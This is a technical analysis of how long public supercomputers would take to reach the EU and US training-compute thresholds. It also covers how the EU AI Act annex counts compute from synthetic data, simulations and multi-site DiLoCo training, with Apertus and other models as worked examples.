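Switching to a shorter number format speeds up training by less than the increase in peak speed. The MI300A, El Capitan's chip, has an FP8 peak twice as high as its BF16 peak. But *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that FP8 made a language-model training step only 1.15 times as fast, and that converting between formats was the bottleneck. On El Capitan, that speedup would cut nine days to about eight. Because H doubles while the speed rises by only 15%, U falls from 30% of the BF16 peak to about 17% of the FP8 peak. Leaving U at 30% would wrongly give between four and five days.

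Longer number formats have a much larger effect on the time needed. The Chinese machine CNIS would reach 10^25 operations in 18 days at 30% of its 16-bit peak. It would take 110 days at 35.5% of its FP32 peak, the rate at which Zhou and colleagues ran their FP32 program on it.

For a GPU machine running 16-bit training, a reasonable estimate of U and A can be wrong by a factor of two or three. That uncertainty rarely changes whether a whole exascale machine could reach 10^25 within a year, because even the slowest case for Frontier takes less than three months. It often does change whether the machine could reach 10^26 in that time. Frontier needs one to two years under the assumptions in the last column, and LineShine needs just over two years at its measured speed, even with no interruptions.

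### Node-hours and allocations

Few scientists get a whole machine for weeks, so it helps to convert the limits to node-hours:

node-hours = C / (3,600 × speed of one node)

A Frontier node has four accelerators. At 32% of their peak it performs 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.8 × 10^18 operations per hour, so 10^25 operations take 5.7 million node-hours. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the machine, so the disagreement over Frontier's node count doesn't affect it. Estimating the node-hours a particular job used still requires the correct number of chips. The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have* describes a trillion-parameter test on 3,072 MI250X GPUs, which would fill 768 nodes. The test, by Dash and colleagues, used 3,072 half-chips, or 384 nodes, so an estimate based on the article would be twice the actual node-hours.

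| Machine and speed | Node-hours to 10^25 | Share of the machine's year | Share of the year for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 32% of 16-bit peak | 5.7 million | 7% | 68% |
| Aurora, AERIS | 2.7 million | 3% | 29% |
| Alps, Apertus | 2.3 million | 10% | 97% |
| LineShine, satellite-image model | 37 million | 19% | 186% |

Node-hours are not comparable across machines because the nodes differ. Aurora's nodes have six accelerators each, Frontier's and Alps' have four, and LineShine's have two processors and no accelerators. The shares of a year assume that every node works all the time, so the real shares are somewhat higher.

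The main route to large amounts of time on Frontier and Aurora is INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that normally distributes about 60% of each machine's time. On Frontier, that is at most 50 million node-hours a year. A project aiming for 10^25 operations would need about a ninth of that, in competition with proposals from every field of science. A project aiming for 10^26 would need 57 million node-hours on Frontier, more than INCITE distributes there in a year. On Aurora, the same project would need about half of INCITE's annual share.

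These proportions make it very unlikely that a centre would cross 10^26 by accident. A centre's management could reach 10^25, but only by deliberately making it a priority. Apertus shows that a public centre can set such a priority. Training the larger model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6 · P · D formula, which is 63% of the EU threshold and about a quarter of what Alps could do in those three months.

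### A run in 21 segments

Time limits on jobs break up long runs even when a project has enough node-hours. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, for example, describes a language model trained on Frontier. The model's developers had enough computing time for only one large run, which used 4,096 half-chips, or 512 nodes, in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, mostly in early December 2024.

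Training on 795 billion tokens took between 7.7 and 9.2 days of computing at 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. The total compute was about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the measured speed per half-chip. The 21 segments used at most 129,000 node-hours, around 2% of the node-hours that 10^25 FLOP would require.

The formula based on the model's design, 6 · P · D, gives a much lower total if someone applies it without knowing that the model reuses layers. With 3.5 billion parameters, the result is only 1.7 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of the total from the hardware. Most language models send each token through every layer once. This one sends each token through a central block of layers 32 times on average during training, and each pass adds arithmetic without adding parameters. The difference has some legal relevance because the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models lies between the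 two totals. The reported speed may include operations that the chips repeated to save memory, but subtracting a quarter of the hardware total for them would still leave about 1.3 × 10^23, which is above the indicator.

The developers could also extend the run whenever more time became available, because it had no built-in end. The training program kept the size of each update constant after a short start-up phase, whereas many programs shrink the updates on a schedule that ends on a fixed date. An open-ended run suits a shared machine, but it makes the total number of operations hard to forecast, and California's SB 53 requires such a forecast.

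At the same speed, 512 nodes would need 15 to 18 months of continuous work to reach 10^25 operations, or roughly 900 to 1,100 jobs of 12 hours. Dividing 10^25 by Frontier's HPL speed gives 86 days, which is too short by a factor of five or six for a job of this size. A run on the whole machine at 32% of peak would still need 50 jobs of 12 hours, with a restart before each.

Scientists can get a whole machine, but usually only for hours. The nuclear physicists had El Capitan for six hours. At 30% of its 16-bit peak, it would perform about 2.7 × 10^23 operations in that time, so a model would need about 37 such sessions to reach 10^25. Dongarra describes a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds that used 20,480 LineShine nodes for 22.6 hours. A training run of that length at the speed of the satellite-image model would perform 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

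Many scientific models would have little use for more compute. The 40-billion-parameter version of AERIS processed 50 weather snapshots per second on 10,080 nodes of Aurora, and its developers estimated that a complete training on 3 million snapshots would take about 15 hours, which works out to around 6 × 10^23 operations. Their data cover 1979 to 2018 at six-hour intervals, or about 58,000 different snapshots, so this training would already go through the data about 50 times. Reaching 10^25 would take more than 800 passes, and a model gains less from each repetition. The 80-billion-parameter version needs more operations per snapshot, but it also ran less efficiently. With a much smaller batch, it sustained 5.27 exaflop/s on 8,320 nodes, a little over 60% of the smaller version's speed per node.

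### Smaller and newer public machines

A machine below exascale can reach 10^25 operations within a few months. LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy each sustain less than half an exaflop/s on HPL, but Raffi and colleagues list their 16-bit peaks as 4.56 and 4.31 exaflop/s. At 30% utilization, each would need about three months to reach 10^25 operations and well over two years to reach 10^26.

The next public machines will shorten these times considerably. In October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory and Nvidia announced two systems with Blackwell chips, Equinox with 10,000 and Solstice with 100,000. Raffi and colleagues give a 16-bit speed of 360 petaflop/s for a rack of 72 chips of this generation, or 5 petaflop/s per chip. That is about the chip's FP8 peak for ordinary matrices, so the 16-bit figure almost certainly applies only if the chip can skip half of the matrix entries. Half that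 speed, 2.5 petaflop/s per chip, is the better value of H for training.

With that peak and 30% utilization, Equinox would reach 10^25 in 15 days and 10^26 in five months. Solstice would need a day and a half for 10^25 and 15 days for 10^26 if its speed grew in proportion to its size, but it would probably take longer, because speed grew more slowly than size in the largest language-model tests on Frontier. The 30% utilization may also be too high. At the Beam model's 21%, Equinox would need 22 days for 10^25 and more than seven months for 10^26.

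Neither machine is in the top ten of the November 2026 list, for which TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Equinox's absence doesn't show whether it is running. If its chips are B200s, their combined FP64 peak is about 0.4 exaflop/s, which is less than Alps, in tenth place, achieves on HPL. With B300s, the peak would be far lower.

Other laboratories have announced machines with different chips. At Oak Ridge, Lux is to use AMD's MI355X, and Discovery, planned for 2028, is to use AMD's MI430X. The French machine Alice Recoque is also to use the MI430X, while Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Such plans often change before delivery, so a figure per chip is more useful than a date for each machine. An accelerator with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaflop/s, roughly that of the MI355X and Blackwell, performs 6.5 × 10^19 operations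 a day at 30% utilization. About 5,100 of them would reach 10^25 operations in 30 days, and about 4,200, less than half the number of chips in Alps, would reach 10^26 in a year. The same calculation for Rubin and the MI430X requires their own 16-bit peaks.

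## Which computation belongs to a model's total

The previous section gave times as if a model's total came from one training run. Most models go through several stages of training, and much of the computing done to develop them never changes a parameter of the finished model. For example, the project behind version 1.5 of Apertus had 9 million chip-hours on Alps, but the logged main runs of its two models used only about 2 million. A model's legal total depends on which of the other jobs count toward it, and near a threshold that choice can matter as much as the utilization.

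### The European Commission's list

Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) contrasts this wording with Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph in the AI Act's preamble, makes clear that fine-tuning counts in the EU. The total covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, which also include pre-training (the first and usually longest stage) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a computer produces).

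The general rule in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, in particular everything that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a developer starts from an existing model, the compute used to produce the inherited parameters counts too.

For synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, developers have to count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they later threw away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. This can add up quickly. A model takes about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so the cost of generating D training tokens is roughly

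2 · G · D / f

where G is the number of parameters in the generating model and f is the share of its output that the developer keeps. If the generating model is as large as the model in training and the developer keeps a tenth of the output, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each training token. Training on that token takes only six.

The annex also gives examples of compute that developers may leave out:

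- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
- evaluating the model or testing it for dangerous behaviour;
- experiments that improve the model only through what researchers learn from them, including failed attempts to generate data;
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training;
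- repeating calculations to save memory.

Compute spent generating rejected samples counts toward a model's total, but compute spent on failed experiments does not, although a developer discards both. According to the annex, a developer who keeps the 10 best of 100 samples could not have selected them without generating all 100. A failed experiment leaves nothing in the training data. An odd side effect of the exemption for public data is that a developer could lower a model's total by publishing the data it was trained on.

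This broad total applies only when a developer assesses whether a model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. For other models, the annex defines training compute as the operations that directly contribute to parameter updates. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 operations for training and 5 × 10^22 for generating private data. The cumulative total is 1.3 × 10^23, but the developer would compare only the 8 × 10^22 training operations with the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models.

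The 30% tolerance is measured from the developer's reported estimate. A report of 8 × 10^24 is acceptable if the developer believes the true figure lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The tolerance sets how accurate an estimate has to be, and developers do not have to add 30% to their estimates. But if an estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could exceed 10^25 and still be within the tolerance.

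### A narrower test

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a simpler test, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Under this test, generating ordinary synthetic data does not count, even if the data are private. Erben and colleagues compare such data to a dataset written by people, because a developer can store either one, sell it or use it to train a different model. They also doubt that anyone could measure the compute behind synthetic data reliably. One developer may keep one sample in 10 while another keeps one in 100, so identical data can take very different amounts of compute to produce. The preference dataset UltraFeedback used 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose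 their compute. A rule that counted generation would also treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys the same data.

The computation a model uses to generate its own training data counts toward its total. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, because the program searched through possible continuations, while training on the move took about 10^11. A count limited to parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. The games were also most useful to the version of the program that played them, so Erben and colleagues treat them as part of its training.

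The table compares the two approaches.

| Computation | European Commission's annex | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private data that other models could reuse | Counts, including rejected samples | Does not count |
| Generating public data that other models could reuse | Does not count | Does not count |
| Private self-play during training | Counts | Counts |
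| Training a reward or teacher model that then stays fixed | Does not count | Does not count |
| Evaluation and failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |

The study's test is easier to apply, but it would let a developer exclude much of its computation from the total by using more of it on data and less on training. The test also fits poorly with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation by name, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, so the annex is closer to the law on this point.

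Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This saves work at little risk when a model is far from any limit, but near a limit it could hide that the model has exceeded it. For example, a developer who counted 9 × 10^24 operations and left out just under 20% of the total would have used about 1.12 × 10^25, which is over a limit of 10^25.

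### Two estimates of the same total

Erben and colleagues also compared the results of 6 · P · D with those of the hardware formula for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

A gap of that size can be inside or outside the Commission's 30% tolerance, depending on which figure the developer reports. If the estimates are 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the higher is 40% above the lower, but the lower is only 29% below the higher. A developer who reports the higher figure is therefore within the tolerance whichever estimate is correct.

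The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold:

C = √(C₁ · C₂)

C₁ is the estimate from the hardware, and C₂ is the estimate from the model's design. When they differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is 18% above the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is 18% above the mean. Both estimates stay within 30% of the mean as long as they differ by less than a factor of about 1.7. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. The two means are usually close, but for estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

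Averaging helps if both estimates have independent random errors, but not if one is wrong for a known reason, such as chip-hours that include evaluation jobs, or if the utilization figure comes from the model's design. When the estimates differ widely, looking for a mistake is more useful than averaging them. Erben and colleagues also suggest this, noting that the hardware estimate normally includes all the work done on the chips and is therefore an upper bound.

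Requiring both figures has a drawback that the study only partly addresses. It describes the hardware method as preferable for regulation because that method reveals less about a company's techniques. A developer who must also report 6 · P · D has to disclose the number of parameters and training tokens, which many companies keep secret.

Scientific models can produce much larger gaps. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes image models of the fine structure of the human brain, trained on JUPITER. The researchers calculated 9.42 × 10^22 operations from the models' matrix multiplications, and the training took 315,973 chip-hours. Those figures imply a utilization of about 8% of the nominal 16-bit peak. An inspector who assumed 30% utilization would estimate 3.4 × 10^23 operations from the chip-hours, more than three times the calculated total.

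That project's published total covers models of three sizes, so each model's total is smaller. The researchers left abandoned training attempts out of the figure and listed 32,751 chip-hours for linear probes separately. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests what a finished model has learned, so it counts as evaluation under the annex.

### Apertus and the EU threshold

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is a useful test of these rules because it was trained on a public machine and its total is close to 10^25 operations. For version 1.0, 6 · P · D gives 6.3 × 10^24. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the model and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more.

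Nearly all of the difference comes from the operations that compare tokens. The published script assumes sequences of 4,096 tokens and counts a comparison between every pair. A language model needs only about half of these, because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Counting only the necessary comparisons would reduce the total to about 6.5 × 10^24. But the script uses the same sequence length throughout, so it leaves out the extra work of the later stage that extended the model's context to 65,536 tokens.

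Version 1.5 continued from the parameters of version 1.0, so under the annex its total includes the computation used for version 1.0. The main stages used about 2 trillion more tokens, which adds 8.4 × 10^23 operations by the formula 6 · P · D. That brings the total to about 7.6 × 10^24 before post-training. Adding 30% gives 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

The result changes if the count includes the stages on longer documents. Xu, Turki and colleagues list operations per second and tokens per second for each stage, and dividing the first by the second gives the operations per token. Each token took about 4.6 × 10^11 operations in the main stages and 1.4 × 10^12 in the final step, which had a context of 262,144 tokens. The long-document stages contributed a tenth of the new tokens but about 17% of the new operations. That share may be somewhat too high, because the program skipped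 comparisons between unrelated documents and the reported speeds may not reflect this.

| Method | Total before post-training | Total plus 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 · P · D for the main stages of both versions | 7.1 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Detailed count for 1.0, 6 · P · D for the main stages of 1.5 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Detailed count for 1.0, logged speeds for all listed stages of 1.5 | 7.85 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |

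The best estimate is below the threshold in every row. Within the Commission's tolerance, the true value could exceed the threshold only in the last row.

Post-training could add a little or a lot to a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems. A 20% share would bring Apertus's total to about 9.8 × 10^24.

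The Apertus team published the data for supervised fine-tuning and the model-generated answers used to teach the model which responses people prefer, so the compute used to generate them does not count towards the model's total under the annex. The compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, when the model was trained on problems with checkable solutions, would count unless the team published those answers too.

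Future versions will have less room below the threshold. If each one continued training from the last and added another 1.1 × 10^24 operations, the second would bring the total to about 10^25, even though no single update came close to the threshold.

### Logged hours and allotted hours

For version 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues logged 1.5 million chip-hours for the main stages of the 70-billion-parameter model and about 225,000 for those of the smaller model. Including the long-document stages, the two models used roughly 2 million. The 9 million allotted hours also had to cover post-training, evaluation, small comparison experiments and other project work. Under the annex, post-training would count toward the larger model's total, but evaluation and the experiments would not. The smaller model has its own total.

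An inspector who knew only the allotment of 9 million chip-hours could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model exceeded the threshold. The larger model averaged 17% of the nominal peak across its logged hours. At that rate, the full allotment would come to 5.4 × 10^24 operations, about five times what the larger model's logged stages required. Adding this to the total for version 1.0 would put the model at 1.2 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

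The hardware formula could lead to the same error for version 1.0 alone. That version's main run took about 6 million chip-hours, or 1.07 × 10^25 operations at the 50% utilization in the annex's example. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the 6 million hours an underestimate because the figure excludes model loading, failures and downtime. Adding those hours would make the estimate worse unless the inspector also lowered the utilization.

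### How smaller developers count

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives a total that others can check step by step. The technology company Engineering Group trained EngGPT2, an Italian and English language model, on up to 512 Nvidia A100 chips. The team applied the hardware formula to each phase separately.

| Phase | Chip-hours | Utilization | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
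| Training on long documents | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 |

EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. For the 2.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, 6 · P · D gives 4.5 × 10^22 operations, so the hardware estimate for that phase is about 23% higher. Part of the gap comes from rounding the parameter count. The paper's more precise figure of 20.27% of parameters per token, or about 3.2 billion, raises the result to 4.9 × 10^22. The formula also leaves out comparisons between tokens, while the hardware estimate may include time when the chips weren't training at their usual speed.

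Using all 16 billion parameters by mistake would give 2.4 × 10^23, more than four times the developers' total. The error would move EngGPT2 above the 10^23 indicator, though still far below 10^25. Assuming 50% utilization would also put it above the indicator, at 1.4 × 10^23. Measuring utilization separately for each phase made much less difference. Applying the 21% from pre-training to all 253,000 hours would have raised the total by only about 5%.

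Ciarfaglia and colleagues conclude that their model is general-purpose but does not pose systemic risk. The conclusion about systemic risk is well supported, since the total is less than a hundredth of the threshold. The compute does not show that the model is general-purpose, because it is below the Commission's indicator of 10^23 FLOP. However, the guidelines allow for a model below that figure that is exceptionally general, and a developer can also choose to accept the duties as a precaution.

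*Thomson* (2026) uses the same formula and adds an upper bound. It estimates 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger of its two models, from about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200. At 100% utilization, the same hours would give 7.1 × 10^23. This is a good way to handle doubtful utilization figures. The paper uses 85% for one stage, far above the rates measured on Alps and Frontier, but even a large error in that figure could not bring the total for the listed hours close to 10^25.

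The ceiling covers only the work done in those hours. One of the main stages was continued pre-training, which starts from an existing model, and the total comes entirely from the reported chip-hours. The compute used to train the original model therefore appears to be missing, although the annex would include it. When a developer adapts someone else's large model, this inherited compute may be many times larger than everything the developer can measure.

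*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for the stages that led to the released version. It leaves out tests, abandoned runs, retries, experimental branches and the computing used for translation. Most of these exclusions are consistent with the annex. Excluding translation may not be, because text that an AI model has translated for training is synthetic data, and the computing used to produce it counts if the text stays private. Retries are a less obvious case, because the annex does not mention them and the updates lost in a failure never reach the final model.

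### Simulations that produce training data

A research team using a scientific supercomputer may train a model on the output of numerical simulations, for example of the atmosphere or of new materials, which the same machine computed earlier in FP64. Whether the simulations count toward the model's total matters more here than on commercial clusters. If they count, their operations could far exceed those of the training itself. At its HPL speed, Frontier performs about 4 × 10^25 operations in a year, four times the EU threshold. In five days at that speed, it performs as many operations as a complete training of the weather model AERIS would require.

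These figures are close to an upper limit, because most simulation programs run well below HPL speed. Frontier's speed on the HPCG benchmark is about 1% of its HPL result, and at that speed a year of simulation would come to only 4 × 10^23 operations.

The argument for counting simulations starts with recital 111, which covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities and lists synthetic data generation as one example. The annex's general rule is also broad enough to include simulations that supply training data, since they clearly contribute to what the model can do. Using FP64 does not exclude them, because the Commission counts operations equally at every precision.

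The argument against counting simulations relies on the more specific wording. For private synthetic data, the annex tells developers to count "the forward passes used to generate the data". A conventional weather simulation has none, because it involves no neural network. This suggests that the Commission was thinking of data generated by AI models. The recital also refers to an activity's intended purpose. A centre that simulated the climate to study it was not trying to improve a model that someone trained on the results ten years later.

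It is also unclear whether simulation output is "synthetic data". If it is, the exemption for public data applies, and a team that trains on a published archive doesn't have to count the operations that produced it. Otherwise, neither the exemption nor the rule on forward passes applies, which leaves only the general rule. Read literally, that rule could cover the operations behind a public archive even if nobody recorded them. This would be strange, since developers don't have to count the compute behind public text written by an AI model.

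Under the test proposed by Erben and colleagues, an existing simulation archive would not count toward a model's total, because it does not depend on the model and other teams can reuse it. They do count active learning, in which a program finds the cases where the model performs worst and requests new data for them, because the inputs depend on the model's current state. They count such data because other models cannot easily reuse them, but that may not hold for physics. The calculated energy of a group of atoms is equally valid for any model, regardless of which model prompted the calculation.

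The same problem arises on a smaller scale with language models. During the reinforcement learning of Apertus 1.5, CPUs on a separate cluster, outside the Alps allocation, ran the tests that checked the model's code. Those operations helped determine how the parameters changed, but they involved no neural network and would not appear in a count of GPU-hours. They were probably a negligible part of the total, but a compute-intensive physical simulation used in place of the code tests could be the largest part.

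The annex does not mention numerical simulation, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision. On the most sensible reading, simulations count when a developer runs them mainly to train a particular model and keeps the results private, but the computation behind older archives and published data does not. A developer who records simulation compute separately from training compute can include or exclude it later.

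For now, the question matters little in practice in the EU, because the 10^25 threshold does not normally apply to models that can only predict weather or simulate physical systems. It would matter for a general-purpose language model trained partly on private simulations, and more so under an international cap that also covered scientific models. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 operations, which Frontier performs in less than nine days at its HPL speed.

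## Training split across several sites

A developer can split the training of one model across several computing centres. The EU and state thresholds apply to the total number of operations used to train the model, so the developer adds up the operations from every site, wherever the sites are. But to apply a limit on a cluster's speed, a regulator first has to decide which machines form one cluster.

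### Adding up the sites

For a run at several sites, the hardware formula becomes a sum:

C = Σ (Nᵢ · Lᵢ · Hᵢ · Uᵢ)

The index i identifies the site. Suppose a consortium trains one language model on parts of Frontier, Aurora and Alps. The chip counts and durations in the table are invented, but the utilization figures are close to those measured on each machine.

| Machine | Accelerators | Days | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization | Operations |
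|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 8,000 | 40 | 383 | 30% | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Aurora | 9,000 | 25 | 458 | 37% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alps | 4,096 | 45 | 989 | 31% | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Total | 21,096 | | | | 1.14 × 10^25 |

Each centre performs less than half of 10^25 operations, but the model's total is 14% above the EU threshold.

The European Commission's annex allows a weighted average of H for mixed chips, but this works only if all the chips run for the same time at similar utilization. Using the average peak, the average utilization and the full 45 days for every chip would give 1.43 × 10^25, about a quarter too high. Calculating each site separately avoids this error.

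Adding chips at other sites shortens a training run without changing its total compute. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with a 2-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They kept the number of tokens and operations fixed and periodically added chips, up to four times the original number. The run with the most extra chips finished in 62% of the original time.

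### What counts as one cluster

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss limits on total operations and cluster speed. They note that large distributed clusters depend on fast connections between processors, but consider connection speed too complex and variable to use as a trigger for pausing AI development. A speed limit that ignores connections needs another way to define which processors count as one cluster, such as by building or owner.

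Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. Under that definition, the consortium's three sites would be three clusters, even while they trained one model.

The three parts in the example have 16-bit peaks of 3.1, 4.1 and 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If each were a separate machine, all three would be below the cap of 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues propose. Together they would reach 1.12 × 10^19. They would therefore breach the cap under a rule that treated jointly used machines as one cluster, but only while the run lasted.

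The boundary also matters when a speed cap is combined with a cap on total operations. Three facilities training one model at 10^19 FLOP/s each would reach 10^27 operations in just over a year, a third of the time one facility would need. The cap on the total would still apply in the same way.

### Exchanging results after every batch

The simplest way to train one model in several places is synchronous data parallelism, with a full copy of the model at each site. After every batch, the sites average their gradients (the results of the backward pass) and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. Apart from small rounding differences, the result is the same as processing the whole batch in one place.

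This method needs very fast connections. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 16-bit gradient takes up 140 gigabytes. In the first Apertus run, 4,096 chips on Alps took about 5.7 seconds per batch. If two sites had shared that work equally, each would have had to send and receive 140 gigabytes every 5.7 seconds, or about 200 gigabits per second in each direction.

At 5 gigabits per second, the same exchange would take almost four minutes, and the chips would spend less than 3% of their time on training. The run would take about 40 times as long to do the same total computation, so a compute estimate that assumes typical utilization would be far too high.

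### Exchanging results less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces this traffic by letting each site train alone for many batches. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2023. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same global model, whose parameters are w.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H batches. These are the local steps.
3. Site i subtracts the starting parameters from its new ones and sends the difference, Δᵢ, to a server.
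4. The server averages these differences. It can give each site a weight pᵢ equal to its share of the tokens processed in that round.
5. The server uses the average to change the global model. This is the outer update.
6. The server sends the new global model to all sites, and the next round begins.

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, write the outer update in two lines:

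v_new = w + η · Σ (pᵢ · Δᵢ)

w_new = v_new + β · (v_new − v_old)

The factor η sets how far the global model moves along the average change. The second line adds momentum, which carries the model further in the direction it has been moving, and v_old is the value of v from the previous round. Palanciyan and colleagues set η to 0.7 and β to 0.9. With η = 1 and β = 0, the server would average the sites' models.

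The amount of data exchanged falls by a factor of H. With H = 100, the two sites in the Apertus example would exchange 140 gigabytes every nine and a half minutes, an average of about 2 gigabits per second.

Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's newer version, divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one after each batch while training continues. The server does not have to wait for slow or failed sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulated bandwidth requirement for eight data centres of 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for synchronous data parallelism. The sites can also exchange shorter numbers. In one test by Douillard and colleagues, reducing them from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's loss by 0.09%, while reducing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

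The outer update adds almost nothing to the total training compute. In the tests by Palanciyan and colleagues, 100 batches contained about 20 million tokens, and processing them takes about 120 million operations per parameter. The outer update takes about ten. The formula 6 · P · D therefore still works if D is the total number of tokens processed across all sites.

Counting batches is less reliable. In Decoupled DiLoCo, sites run at different speeds and have completed different numbers of local steps by the end of training. In the system built by Palanciyan and colleagues, the global step counter advances by the largest number of steps any site took in that round, so multiplying the counter by the combined batch size would overstate the total whenever another site took fewer steps. Both systems also count the tokens each site processes, and those counts are the better source for D.

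### The cost in model quality

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measures this effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two computers, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged results after every batch, 35.4 when they exchanged them every 128 batches, and 36.4 when they exchanged them every 512. With four computers, however, exchanging results every 128 batches worked better than exchanging them after every batch.

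Palanciyan and colleagues found a larger loss in quality. Their model reached a perplexity of 34.7 when trained at three sites and 28.2 at one, with the same number of tokens and the same combined batch size. A higher learning rate (larger parameter updates) improved the single-site result to 24.5, so the gap could have been wider.

Google's tests found almost no loss in quality. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its average score was 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training. In separate tests with a smaller model, DiLoCo did slightly worse than conventional training after 26 billion tokens but better after 1.3 trillion. Palanciyan and colleagues used only about 4 billion tokens and exchanged results less often, which may explain part of the difference.

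Legal totals do not adjust for this loss. Two models can have the same total even if one learned much less from its training.

### Runs across public machines

Palanciyan and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, using one node's worth of accelerators at each site. The longest run they describe lasted 23.8 hours and processed about 4.3 billion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10^19 operations. If all three nodes had been available throughout, utilization would have been below 3%. Sites left the run four times, so utilization while they were training was higher.

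Exchanges took up part of the lost time. In a separate test with two jobs on LUMI, each round's exchange and checkpoint saving took about 110 seconds, however long the local training lasted. That was 32% of the running time at 100 local steps per round and 3% at 2,000. Differences in speed between sites also left chips idle. When LUMI and Snellius had equal batches, the faster site waited for 75% of each training phase. Giving it more data per step reduced the wait to 8%.

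Li, Li and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chemistry data. They used about 64 nodes on each of four machines, Aurora, Frontier, Perlmutter and Polaris, for eight rounds of about 40 minutes. They report speeds in samples per second, so an upper limit on the number of operations is easier to calculate than the actual total. At 100% of their 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^22 operations.

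The four centres had to reserve these nodes so that the jobs could start together. Without a reservation, one centre's queue could hold up the other three. On Polaris, the median wait for a job of 64 nodes or more was over 100 hours.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, for joint training. The laboratories tested it by continuing the training of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers. They later installed it on classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on restricted data held at the three sites. The paper gives no token counts for this work.

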